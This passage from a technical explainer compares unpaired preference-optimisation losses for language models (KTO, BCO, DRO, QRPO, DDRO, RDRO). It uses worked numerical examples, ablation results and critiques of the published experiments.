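Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require the policy to write many new answers at every step, which is slow. KTO reuses the answers in the current batch instead. It moves them along by one place, so that prompt 1 meets answer 2, prompt 2 meets answer 3, and the last prompt meets answer 1. The policy and the reference model score these mismatched pairs, and KTO averages the log-ratios:

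$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

All $m$ records in the batch share the result, which training treats as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched pairs because people or models chose the answers in them as clear examples of good or bad writing, and those answers have unusually large log-ratios. The mismatched pairs require an extra pass through the model.

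The estimate is biased because the policy did not generate the answers. In the previous section's example with answers A, B and C, the ideal policy has log-ratios of 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Averaging these over the policy's own answers, which are mostly A, gives a KL divergence of 0.19. Averaging them over the reference model's answers gives −0.25. A true KL divergence can never be negative, and the formula would raise this value to 0.

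Mismatching adds a second error, because an answer written for one prompt is usually an unlikely reply to another. The policy may also learn to avoid bad answers whatever the prompt, which lowers the estimate further. The floor at zero reduces the variance of the estimate but pushes it upwards. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept these biases and argue that people's reference points are biased too, because people remember recent examples best.

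Small batches make the estimate $\hat z_0$ noisy. The documentation for TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, recommends at least four records per step. Adding up gradients over many small steps does not help, because each step still computes its own $\hat z_0$ from a few answers.

Later papers define KTO's reference point in different ways. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual, uses one baseline for all prompts and tracks it with a moving average. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps a KL divergence in its formula. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the reference point as the average log-ratio of the good answers in the batch, measured per token. That definition puts the average good answer at the reference point, while the original definition would usually put it above. Results reported for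 "KTO" may therefore come from somewhat different losses.

### One update with numbers

In a hypothetical batch of four records partway through training, β is 0.1, both weights are 1, and the four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of +3, −1, +4 and +2. These average 2, so $\hat z_0$ is 2. The table shows the results for the records themselves. The last column is the factor by which KTO multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-likelihood.

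| Record | Label | Log-ratio | Position relative to $\hat z_0$ | Loss | Weight on the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | +12 | 10 above | 0.27 | 0.020 |
| 2 | Good | −28 | 30 below | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 3 | Bad | +2 | Level | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 4 | Bad | −18 | 20 below | 0.12 | 0.011 |

The update raises the log-likelihoods of answers 1 and 2 and lowers those of 3 and 4. Suppose answer 3 is the single token "no", from the vocabulary of "yes", "no" and "maybe" with logits 2, 1 and 0. With a step size of 1, the update from answer 3 alone lowers the logit of "no" by 0.025 × 0.755, or 0.019, and the probability of "no" falls from 0.245 to 0.239. The naive loss in the previous section lowered the same logit by 0.755 because it lacked the weight of 0.025.

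Record 2 has by far the highest loss and the smallest weight. The policy has become much less likely to write an answer that people labelled good, and KTO does little to correct it.

### Which examples KTO ignores

The derivative of σ explains this. Writing $u = \beta(\rho - z_0)$, the gradient for one record is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{KTO}} = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1 - \sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

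with a minus sign for a good answer and a plus sign for a bad one. At the start of training $u$ is 0 and both σ(u) and 1 − σ(u) are one half, so the weight is β/4. DPO starts at β/2. The product σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) then shrinks in both directions, whereas DPO's weight shrinks only when the policy already ranks the pair correctly. The table gives both weights at β = 0.1 for a good answer.

| Log-ratio minus $z_0$ (KTO) or minus the rejected answer's log-ratio (DPO) | KTO weight | DPO weight |
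|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.007β | 0.993β |
| −20 | 0.105β | 0.881β |
| 0 | 0.250β | 0.500β |
| +20 | 0.105β | 0.119β |
| +50 | 0.007β | 0.007β |

Like DPO's gradient, KTO's shrinks once the policy has learned an example, which avoids the steady push that made the naive loss collapse. KTO's gradient also shrinks on examples where the policy has moved far in the wrong direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a benefit, because a good label on an answer that the policy strongly avoids may be a mistake. They acknowledge that the answer may instead be correct but hard to learn, in which case KTO underfits. As a remedy, they suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

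All log-ratios start at 0, where the weight is largest, so KTO does not discard hard examples at first. An answer labeled good loses influence only after updates from other records lower its log-ratio. This can happen to a nonsensical answer mislabeled as good, because bad labels on similar nonsense push its log-ratio down. It can also happen to a correct proof that shares many steps with wrong ones. The weight depends only on the log-ratio, so the two answers get the same weight when their log-ratios are equal.

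Tiny changes per token can push a long answer onto the flat part of the curve. *LaneRoPE* (2026) had this problem when training models to write several lines of reasoning in parallel. Even before training, the modified models gave existing solutions slightly lower likelihoods than the reference model. If each of 4,000 tokens loses 0.01 in log-likelihood, the log-ratio is −40, and at β = 0.1 the weight is only 7 per cent of its maximum. The paper replaced the lower half of the logistic curve with a straight line so that good answers with low log-ratios would keep their gradient. It also dropped $z_0$ to save computation, since the models began close to the one that generated the data.

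The reference point affects training only through the weights. If a good answer has a log-ratio of +20 and $z_0$ is 0, its weight is 0.105β. If $z_0$ also rises to 20, the weight returns to 0.25β and training continues to raise the answer's probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain this as a defence against crude learning. If the policy makes good answers more likely in a way that raises its overall KL divergence, the reference point rises too and the loss does not improve. But because no gradient passes through $z_0$, KTO never directly reduces the KL divergence.

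### What happens when parts of KTO are removed

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the design by removing or changing one part at a time. They started from Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on demonstrations, and trained each version for one pass through UltraFeedback. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

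| Version | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 31.2 |
| Without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 29.0 |
| Concave value, log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 36.6 |
| Linear value | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 33.6 |

Because the linear version has a constant weight and $z_0$ contributes no gradient, it amounts to the naive loss from the previous section. After one pass through the data, the BBH score collapsed, as the analysis of that loss would suggest, but the other scores did not.

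The concave version uses log σ, as DPO does, so hard examples keep a large weight. Its scores on GSM8K and BBH were close to DPO's 40.0 and 44.1 in the same test. This suggests most of KTO's advantage on these two benchmarks came from ignoring hard examples, which would make sense if many UltraFeedback labels are noisy. On TydiQA, however, the concave version beat standard KTO by 5.4 points.

The evidence for the reference point $z_0$ is weaker. Removing it lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, and the results carry no error bars. Raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 1.33, within the recommended range, lowered the BBH score by 7.2 points, and reducing it to 0.5 lowered the score by 22.1. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the GSM8K score by 8.5 points. Since ordinary changes in these settings affect the scores more than removing $z_0$ does, a single comparison cannot show how much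 $z_0$ helps.

### BCO as a bound on the DPO loss

Jung and colleagues reach a similar loss by another route. They treat alignment as training a classifier that predicts whether an answer is good, with the implied reward $r = \beta\rho$ as its logit. The usual loss for a classifier is binary cross-entropy, which is −log σ(r) for a good answer and −log σ(−r) for a bad one. It needs no pairs, yet it is never smaller than the DPO loss on the same answers. The proof takes one line:

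$$\frac{1}{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)} = (1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b} > 1 + e^{-(a+b)} = \frac{1}{\sigma(a+b)}$$

So σ(a)σ(b) is always below σ(a+b). Setting $a = r_w$ and $b = -r_l$ and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the cross-entropy of the two answers, so reducing the right side lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

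This upper bound can be far above the DPO loss. Suppose that both answers in a pair have become less likely during training, the rejected one more so, and their implied rewards are −2 and −5. The DPO loss is only 0.05, because the good answer's reward is well above the rejected one's. The cross-entropy is 2.13, almost all of it from the good answer, because the classifier counts an answer as good only if its reward is positive.

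BCO corrects this by subtracting a shift δ from every reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[-\log\sigma(r - \delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[-\log\sigma\big(-(r - \delta)\big)\big]$$

The bound still holds, because δ cancels when one shifted reward is subtracted from the other. The terms that make it loose are now $e^{-(r_w-\delta)}$ and $e^{r_l-\delta}$. Their product does not depend on δ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when δ is halfway between the two rewards. In the example, this midpoint is −3.5, and using it as δ reduces the cross-entropy from 2.13 to 0.40.

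BCO sets δ halfway between the average reward of all good answers and the average reward of all bad answers, using a moving average for stability, because single-label data has no pairs whose midpoints it could use. The proof justifies a separate shift for each pair, so this dataset-wide δ is an approximation. The proof also assumes that both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. If the good and bad answers come from different prompts, the cross-entropy no longer bounds a DPO loss on any actual pairs. Jung and colleagues add that minimising an upper bound does not necessarily minimise the DPO loss itself.

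BCO differs from KTO in two ways. First, its weight on a good answer is βσ(−(r − δ)), which follows the DPO column in the table above, so hard examples keep a large weight. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* likewise credits BCO with preserving useful gradients across samples. For the same reason, a mislabelled answer also gets nearly full weight. Second, δ can be negative, while KTO's reference point cannot.

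### How BCO performed

When Jung and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Capybara dataset, KTO's reference point dropped to its floor of zero early on and stayed there. They had first fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers, as developers usually do. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the estimate to approach zero in this case, and suggest fixing it at zero to save computation.

Jung and colleagues argue that KTO's floor of zero on the reference point limits training. After such fine-tuning, the average log-ratio in the dataset is roughly the negative of a KL divergence, so it must fall as the policy learns. A reference point stuck at zero keeps this average near zero, so the policy stays close to its starting point. In their measurements, KTO and plain cross-entropy with δ = 0 both ended at a low KL divergence, while BCO and DPO moved much further from the reference model.

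The experiments used four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds. On two preference-pair datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, plain cross-entropy beat SFT but fell short of DPO. Adding the shift brought BCO level with DPO in most settings. KTO generally scored below both.

Another experiment compared BCO with DPO on HelpSteer2, in which raters score the helpfulness of two answers to each prompt. For BCO, a score of 4 became a thumbs-up and anything lower a thumbs-down, while DPO received the same answers as pairs. BCO had a higher win rate than DPO on all four models. The results were more mixed on standard chat benchmarks with models that had already undergone instruction training.

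| Model | Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.9 |
| | DPO | 8.17 | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| | KTO | 8.24 | 23.4 | 27.8 |
| | BCO | 8.32 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 8.43 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| | DPO | 8.40 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| | KTO | 8.30 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| | BCO | 8.59 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

The confidence intervals for BCO and DPO on Arena-Hard overlap, since they extend about two points either way. On AlpacaEval 2, IPO, which needs pairs, beat BCO on both models, and Qwen scored slightly lower after BCO training than before it.

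Length may explain part of the difference in win rates. On Capybara, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 417 tokens per answer after BCO, 387 after DPO and 323 after KTO. Jung and colleagues note that performance rose roughly with length. They instructed the judge to ignore length, but it may not have done so.

The comparison may also be unfair to KTO. Jung and colleagues trained every method at the same learning rate, at most a tenth of the one that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. For HelpSteer2, where only 38.65 per cent of the labels were thumbs-up, Jung and colleagues' appendix lists $\lambda_U$, the weight on thumbs-down examples, as 1.58. Unless this is a misprint for $\lambda_D$, the weighting made the imbalance worse, and the ratio in the recommended rule was about 0.4 when it should be at least 1.

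The two papers report different results on the shape of the loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO with a concave value function, which is essentially BCO with KTO's reference point, did much worse than standard KTO. Jung and colleagues found little difference between KTO and plain cross-entropy, but a large gain when they added BCO's shift. The choice of reference point may explain some of the difference. But the papers also used different models, learning rates and tests, and neither tested KTO's bounded curve with BCO's shift, which would separate the effect of the loss's shape from that of the reference point.

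### One baseline for every prompt

KTO defines $z_0$ as a separate KL divergence for each prompt but estimates it with one number for the whole batch. BCO uses one δ for the whole dataset. Each method therefore classifies answers using the same log-ratio threshold for every prompt.

Whether a shared reference point is reasonable depends on what the labels mean. The easy and hard prompts in the previous section had the same ideal log-ratios, +0.57 for the better answer and −1.43 for the worse. If the labels mark the better answer to each prompt as good, a threshold of −0.43 separates good from bad on both prompts. If a good label means "scored above 5", no threshold on the log-ratio separates them.

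Training on such labels doesn't teach the model which answer to the easy prompt is better. Both are labelled good, so KTO and BCO push both up with equal weight. If the model can write only these two answers, each half the time, the pushes cancel. In a real model, both answers gain probability at the expense of answers outside the dataset. The two methods therefore assume that a good label means better than what the reference model usually writes for that prompt. Users may sometimes judge this way, for instance by expecting less from a hard question, but labels set by a fixed cut-off on a rating scale don't have this meaning.

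Most of the experiments avoid the problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into a good and a bad record, so their labels are relative to the prompt. HelpSteer2 comes closer to testing it because its threshold is absolute. However, Jung and colleagues removed pairs with equal scores and gave a thumbs-up only to answers with the top score, so no prompt had two good answers. The share of thumbs-up labels implies that about 77 per cent of the prompts had one good and one bad answer, as in a split pair, and the other 23 per cent had two bad ones.

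The published version of BCO does not correct for differences between the prompts in thumbs-up and thumbs-down records. It oversamples thumbs-up records to balance the numbers, but this does not remove any difference in what the prompts are about. Jung and colleagues name the lack of real-world benchmarks with binary labels as the main limitation of their work.

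## Learning a baseline or a density ratio: DRO, DDRO and RDRO

KTO and BCO compare every answer's log-ratio with one shared threshold, which works poorly when labels come from absolute scores and some prompts are harder than others. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) trains a second network to predict a baseline for each prompt. Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO) and Relative Density Ratio Optimization (RDRO) train the model to reproduce the distribution of good answers. They need no learned baseline because they assume that the reference model does equally well on every prompt.

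### The DRO loss

For the ideal policy, the reward of an answer minus β log Z(x) equals β times its log-ratio. Richemond and colleagues write the unknown term, β log Z(x), as V(x) and penalise any departure from this equation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \tau\rho\big)^2\Big]$$

Here τ does the job of β. The policy supplies the log-ratio ρ, and a separate network predicts V(x) from the prompt alone.

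The expression inside the square is the residual. Richemond and colleagues divide the policy's gradient by τ because this worked better in practice. The update for an answer is then its residual times the gradient of its log-likelihood, so a positive residual raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. The update stops when the log-ratio reaches (r − V(x))/τ and reverses if the policy overshoots, whereas KTO and BCO updates never lower a good answer's probability.

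The table uses the easy and hard prompts from the earlier sections to show what V(x) adds. With τ = 1, it compares the correct baselines, 7.43 and 3.43, with a single baseline halfway between them.

| Prompt | Score | Target log-ratio with its own baseline | Target log-ratio with a shared baseline of 5.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | +0.57 | +2.57 |
| Easy | 6 | −1.43 | +0.57 |
| Hard | 4 | +0.57 | −1.43 |
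| Hard | 2 | −1.43 | −3.43 |

With the shared baseline, training pushes the model toward higher probabilities for both answers to the easy prompt and lower probabilities for both answers to the hard one. The better answer to each prompt still has the higher target, because DRO trains on scores rather than labels.

### When the loss has a single solution

Richemond and colleagues prove that the ideal policy and the true baseline together minimise the loss, and that under one condition nothing else does. The loss is an average of squares, so it reaches zero only if every residual is zero. A zero residual means that

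$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{V(x)/\tau}}$$

If this holds for every answer the reference model can produce, V(x) must equal τ log Z(x), because only that value makes the probabilities sum to one. The two networks can therefore be trained separately, with nothing in the loss linking them.

The condition is that the dataset's answers come from a distribution with the same support as the reference model, meaning that both give some probability to exactly the same answers. No finite dataset contains every answer a language model could write, and the missing answers can affect what the model learns. In the earlier example, the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and their rewards are 1, 0 and −1. If the dataset contains only A and B, the loss is zero with a baseline of 1 and probabilities of 0.50 for A and 0.11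 for B. The remaining 0.39 goes to C, the worst answer, which almost doubles its probability.

When each prompt has only one answer, the second network can memorise that answer's score, so that V(x) = r. The loss is then zero even though the policy has not changed. DRO works on such data only if the second network learns general patterns, such as which kinds of prompt tend to get high scores, before it memorises individual scores.

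### Why the baseline matters offline

Reinforcement learning algorithms often subtract a baseline from the reward to make the gradient less noisy. When the training answers are sampled from the policy itself, any baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. Answers in a fixed dataset are not sampled from the policy, so a wrong baseline biases the update.

Suppose the policy still has the probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the dataset contains A and B in equal numbers. Averaged over the dataset, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each logit is the answer's share of the data minus its probability under the policy, which is 0 for A, +0.20 for B and −0.20 for C. Raising V(x) by 1 subtracts these amounts from the update. With a step size of 1, this lowers B's logit by 0.20 and raises C's by 0.20, even though no reward has changed. If the data matched the policy's probabilities,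 all three differences would be zero.

Richemond and colleagues also bound the error that a poor baseline can cause in the policy's log-probabilities. This bound is proportional to the error in V(x) and to 1/τ, so an accurate baseline matters more when the penalty on drift is weak. A constant baseline recovers the ideal policy only if the true baseline is the same for every prompt, which KTO in effect assumes.

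### DRO against KTO

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with two T5 models. T5 uses an older design in which one half of the network reads the prompt and the other half writes the answer. They used Google's PaLM 2 to compare answers to five sets of 1,000 test prompts.

| Win rate | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO over SFT | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO over SFT | 67.5% | 78.2% |
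| DRO over KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

The standard deviations for the last row are 1.0 and 0.8 points, so the judge clearly preferred DRO. DRO's lead was smaller on the larger model.

The KTO baseline was weak in two ways. Richemond and colleagues trained DRO on the full scores but gave KTO binary labels, calling an answer good if it scored above the average of its training batch. Every answer to a hard prompt could therefore be labeled bad, which is when KTO's shared reference point fails. The labels were also unstable, because an answer near the middle could be good in one batch and bad in another. Scores had a standard deviation of 1 and batches held 32 records, so the average would vary by about 0.18 between random batches.

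The other weakness is how τ was tuned for KTO. Richemond and colleagues tried 0.1, 1.0 and 5.0 on the smaller model, and KTO's win rates over SFT were 63.5, 61.9 and 67.5 per cent respectively. The best value was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have done better. They reused 5.0 on the larger model without a new search. DRO did best at its default of τ = 1.0, and its win rate changed by only about half a point as the learning rate rose from 5e-5 to 5e-4.

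An ablation on the smaller model measured what the separate baselines contribute. After 10,000 steps, a quarter of the usual training, DRO beat SFT 76.6 per cent of the time with separate values of V and 72.1 per cent with one value for the whole batch. The 4.5-point difference supports the argument for a baseline that depends on the prompt. But even with one value, DRO did better than fully trained KTO, which beat SFT 67.5 per cent of the time, so most of DRO's 11-point lead over KTO on this measure probably came from other sources, such as the finer scores. Using one network as both policy and baseline did much more harm, reducing the win rate to 55.5 per cent.

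UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, and Richemond and colleagues allowed several records to share a prompt. Because prompts were repeated, the second network could not memorise one score per prompt. The experiment therefore does not show how DRO performs on user logs in which almost every prompt is different.

Few outside researchers have tested DRO, partly because it has no open implementation. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, found that its KL divergence kept growing on two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used a learning rate of 1e-4 for every method, which suited T5 but is very high for these models if all the weights are trained. On AlpacaEval with Llama-3-8B, their own method beat KTO 62.4 per cent of the time and DRO 58.1 per cent, which suggests that DRO may be slightly better than KTO. But they fixed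 τ at 1.0 for all methods, and in the T5 tests that was the best of the three values for DRO and the worst for KTO.

### Replacing the second network with more answers

Richemond and colleagues also tried to remove the second network. For a given policy, the best V(x) is the average of r − τρ over the answers to that prompt. Substituting this average into the loss leaves the variance of r − τρ, which takes at least two answers to estimate. With two answers, the loss compares the difference in rewards with the difference in log-ratios. Replacing the reward difference with a preference label gives the pairwise loss IPO. To keep to one answer per prompt, they measured the variance across the batch instead. This version performed better than SFT but worse than DRO with two networks.

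Faye and colleagues estimate Z(x) by summing over the answers in the dataset for each prompt. This makes the target probabilities of those few answers sum to one, so a policy that matched the targets exactly would give every other answer zero probability.

Z(x) is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers. Estimating it by sampling new answers is infeasible for ordinary rewards, because a few rare answers with very high rewards dominate the average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that with normally distributed rewards and β at 0.1, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

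Their method, QRPO, changes the reward so that Z(x) is known in advance. The new reward is the share of the reference model's answers to the prompt that score no higher than the training answer. If scores vary continuously, this share is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and the normaliser is always

$$Z = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

At β = 0.1 the baseline β log Z is 0.77. An answer better than 77 per cent of the reference model's answers should keep its probability, the best should become ten times as likely, and a median one should become about a fifteenth as likely.

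QRPO updates the policy on one answer at a time, but developers need a reward model and 1 to 20 reference answers per prompt to compute the shares. With a single reference answer, the new reward is 1 if the training answer scored at least as well and 0 otherwise. In that case QRPO still compares two answers, even though the reference answer never enters the policy's gradient.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models for each method. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Magpie-Air dataset, QRPO scored 50.6 per cent on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 47.7. On UltraFeedback, the scores were 49.8 and 39.4. With Mistral 7B, QRPO scored 44.4 and DPO 42.1 on Magpie-Air, and the two were equal on UltraFeedback. On programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes, QRPO reached 32.7 per cent and DPO 30.2. These results show that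 training on scores can compete with DPO, but it is unclear how much the exact normaliser contributed, because QRPO was not compared with DRO or KTO.

### Aiming for the distribution of good answers

DDRO, which Higuchi and Suzuki introduced in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, needs only good and bad labels. It treats the good answers in a dataset as samples from a distribution $p^+$ and the bad ones as samples from $p^-$, and trains the policy to match $p^+$. The method assumes that the reference model's answers are a fixed mixture of the two:

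$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \alpha\,p^+(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,p^-(y \mid x)$$

Under this assumption, annotators would label a fraction α of the reference model's answers good. A developer could sample from $p^+$ by generating many answers with the reference model and discarding the bad ones. If half are good, discarding the bad half doubles the frequency of every answer that annotators always label good. DDRO and RDRO try to train the policy to generate answers from this filtered distribution directly.

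Bayes' rule shows how this relates to DRO:

$$\log \frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \log P(\text{good} \mid x, y) - \log P(\text{good} \mid x)$$

The left side is the log-ratio of the ideal policy. The first term on the right acts as a reward. The second term, the logarithm of the share of good answers to the prompt, takes the place of V(x). Assuming a constant α means using the same baseline, log α, for every prompt.

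Real prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose the reference model answers an easy prompt well 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 10 per cent of the time. Filtering would make each good answer 1.11 times as common on the easy prompt and ten times as common on the hard one. With α at 0.5, both methods assume a factor of 2 for each prompt. That is impossible on the easy prompt, where the good answers would have a total probability of 1.8. On the hard prompt, it would raise their total probability only from 0.1 to 0.2, whereas the ideal policy raises it to 1.

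Takahashi and colleagues, who developed RDRO, accept that the assumption may fail on the data they used. They suggest training a small model to predict α for each prompt, which would bring back a learned baseline. The assumption also requires answers that the reference model could plausibly have written, but their datasets contain answers from other models.

### What statistical consistency guarantees

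A training method is statistically consistent if the trained model converges to the correct one as the amount of data grows. For DDRO, the correct model is $p^+$, the distribution of answers that annotators label good. Higuchi and Suzuki argue that DPO is not consistent because it relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts each preference from the difference between two answers' scores. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. To match these preferences equally well, the differences A − B, B − C and C − A would have to be equal. But they always sum to zero, so each would be zero, and the model would predict 50 per cent for every pair no matter how much data it had.

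DDRO's guarantee requires that the mixture assumption holds, the policy can represent $p^+$, and training finds the best solution. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the good answers alone is also consistent in this sense, since raising the likelihood of samples from $p^+$ recovers $p^+$ given enough of them. Consistency is therefore not evidence that the bad answers help. Neither the DDRO nor the RDRO experiments include SFT on the good answers, which would have measured what the bad answers add.

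The formal bounds are not very informative for datasets of practical size. Higuchi and Suzuki bound the average squared difference between the policy's probabilities and those of $p^+$, and the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. It also contains a factor of $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the probability of the rarest good answer. If that answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, then $m$ is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ and the factor is about $2 \times 10^{18}$.

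Takahashi and colleagues prove a bound for RDRO without that factor. But both bounds limit the squared gap between two probabilities, and when those are around a billionth, the squared gap is tiny for almost any policy, good or bad.

### Why DDRO's gradients spike

DDRO estimates the ratio of bad to good answers, $g = p^-/p^+$. Replacing $p^+$ with the policy in the mixture equation gives

$$g_\theta = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \alpha\right)$$

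and the loss is that of a classifier that tells good answers from bad:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log(1+g_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log(1+1/g_\theta)\big]$$

When α is 0.5, the loss on a good answer simplifies to log 2 − ρ, so the pull on the answer has a constant strength of 1, as in the naive loss that caused collapse in earlier experiments. The loss on a bad answer becomes $\log 2 - \log(2 - e^{\rho})$, where $e^{\rho}$ is the answer's probability relative to the reference model. As a bad answer approaches twice its original probability, $g_\theta$ approaches zero and the push against the answer grows without limit.

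| Probability of a bad answer relative to the reference model | Push in the original loss | Push in the stabilised loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.90 |
| 1.99 | 199 | 0.99 |

The probability of a bad 200-token answer doubles if each token becomes just 0.35 per cent more likely. Training on good answers often makes bad ones more likely too, so a few records can produce very large gradients. Takahashi and colleagues trace the instability to the ratio $p^-/p^+$ itself, which is infinite for any answer that occurs among the bad ones but never among the good.

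Higuchi and Suzuki saw these spikes in early runs, so they passed each record's loss through log σ to stabilise it. The last column of the table shows the effect when α is 0.5. Takahashi and colleagues point out that the stabilised loss no longer has the consistency guarantee, because the proof applies to the original loss.

The fix also makes the loss pull hardest on good answers whose probability has already risen most. When α is 0.5, the pull on a good answer is $q/(q+2)$, where $q$ is the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The pull rises from 0.33 at the start of training to 0.83 once the answer is ten times as likely. The KL penalty in DDRO's formula cannot restrain the policy, because Higuchi and Suzuki exclude it from the gradient for stability.

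The DDRO paper compares DDRO with KTO and BCO on three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B, using a version of UltraFeedback with unpaired labels. DDRO scored highest for truthful answers on all four models. On AlpacaEval, KTO led DDRO by 14 to 15 points, which the paper calls a slight gap. KTO trained at a learning rate of 5e-6 and DDRO at 5e-7, so part of this gap may come from how far training moved each policy.

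DDRO beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 4 to 8 points with every model when trained on paired data, which it used as separate records. The two methods scored similarly on other benchmarks. Higuchi and Suzuki used a learning rate of 5e-7 for both, which makes this comparison more even than the one with KTO.

### RDRO's bounded ratio

RDRO replaces $p^-/p^+$ with the ratio of good answers to the whole mixture:

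$$r^* = \frac{p^+}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{p^+}{\alpha p^+ + (1-\alpha)p^-} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The largest value occurs when an answer is never bad, since the fraction then reduces to 1/α. The policy's estimate of this ratio is $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, or $e^{\rho}$. Fitting it with the same kind of classifier gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDRO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[(1+\alpha)\log(1+e^{\rho}) - \rho\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[(1-\alpha)\log(1+e^{\rho})\big]$$

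The gradient multiplies each answer's log-likelihood gradient by one of two coefficients:

$$c^+ = (1+\alpha)\,\sigma(\rho) - 1, \qquad c^- = (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(\rho)$$

A negative coefficient raises the probability of an answer and a positive one lowers it. The coefficient stays between −1 and α for good answers and between 0 and 1 − α for bad ones, so no single record can dominate a batch. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, shrinks the combined update, but by then a few extreme records may already have set its direction.

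The coefficient for a good answer reaches zero when the answer's probability under the policy is 1/α times its original probability. The table shows both coefficients at α = 0.5.

| Probability relative to the reference model | Log-ratio | Coefficient if good | Coefficient if bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.86 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2.30 | +0.36 | 0.45 |

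The loss pushes a good answer up until the probability of the whole answer has doubled, at a log-ratio of 0.69 nats (units of natural logarithm), and pushes it back down beyond that point. If a good answer has lost probability, the loss pushes it up strongly, as in BCO, whereas KTO would reduce its weight.

Doubling is a modest change for a long answer. At a gap of 0.69, DPO with β = 0.1 has only reduced its weight from 0.50β to 0.48β. RDRO has no β to widen this range. Developers can lower α to allow larger changes, but even at α = 0.1 the pull stops at 2.30 nats, or about 1.2 per cent per token in a 200-token answer. This limit follows from the aim of filtering the reference model's own answers, and it would be too strict if the good answers came from a much better model.

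### How RDRO performed

Takahashi and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models on two datasets. UF-G has 6,088 good and 9,644 bad answers from UltraFeedback, with only one answer taken from each pair. MIX-14K has 6,750 good and 6,750 bad answers, made by splitting pairs. They set α to the share of good answers, which is 0.39 for UF-G and 0.5 for MIX-14K. For DPO and SimPO, they used the original pairs behind MIX-14K. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three runs.

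| Dataset | Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G | KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| | DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
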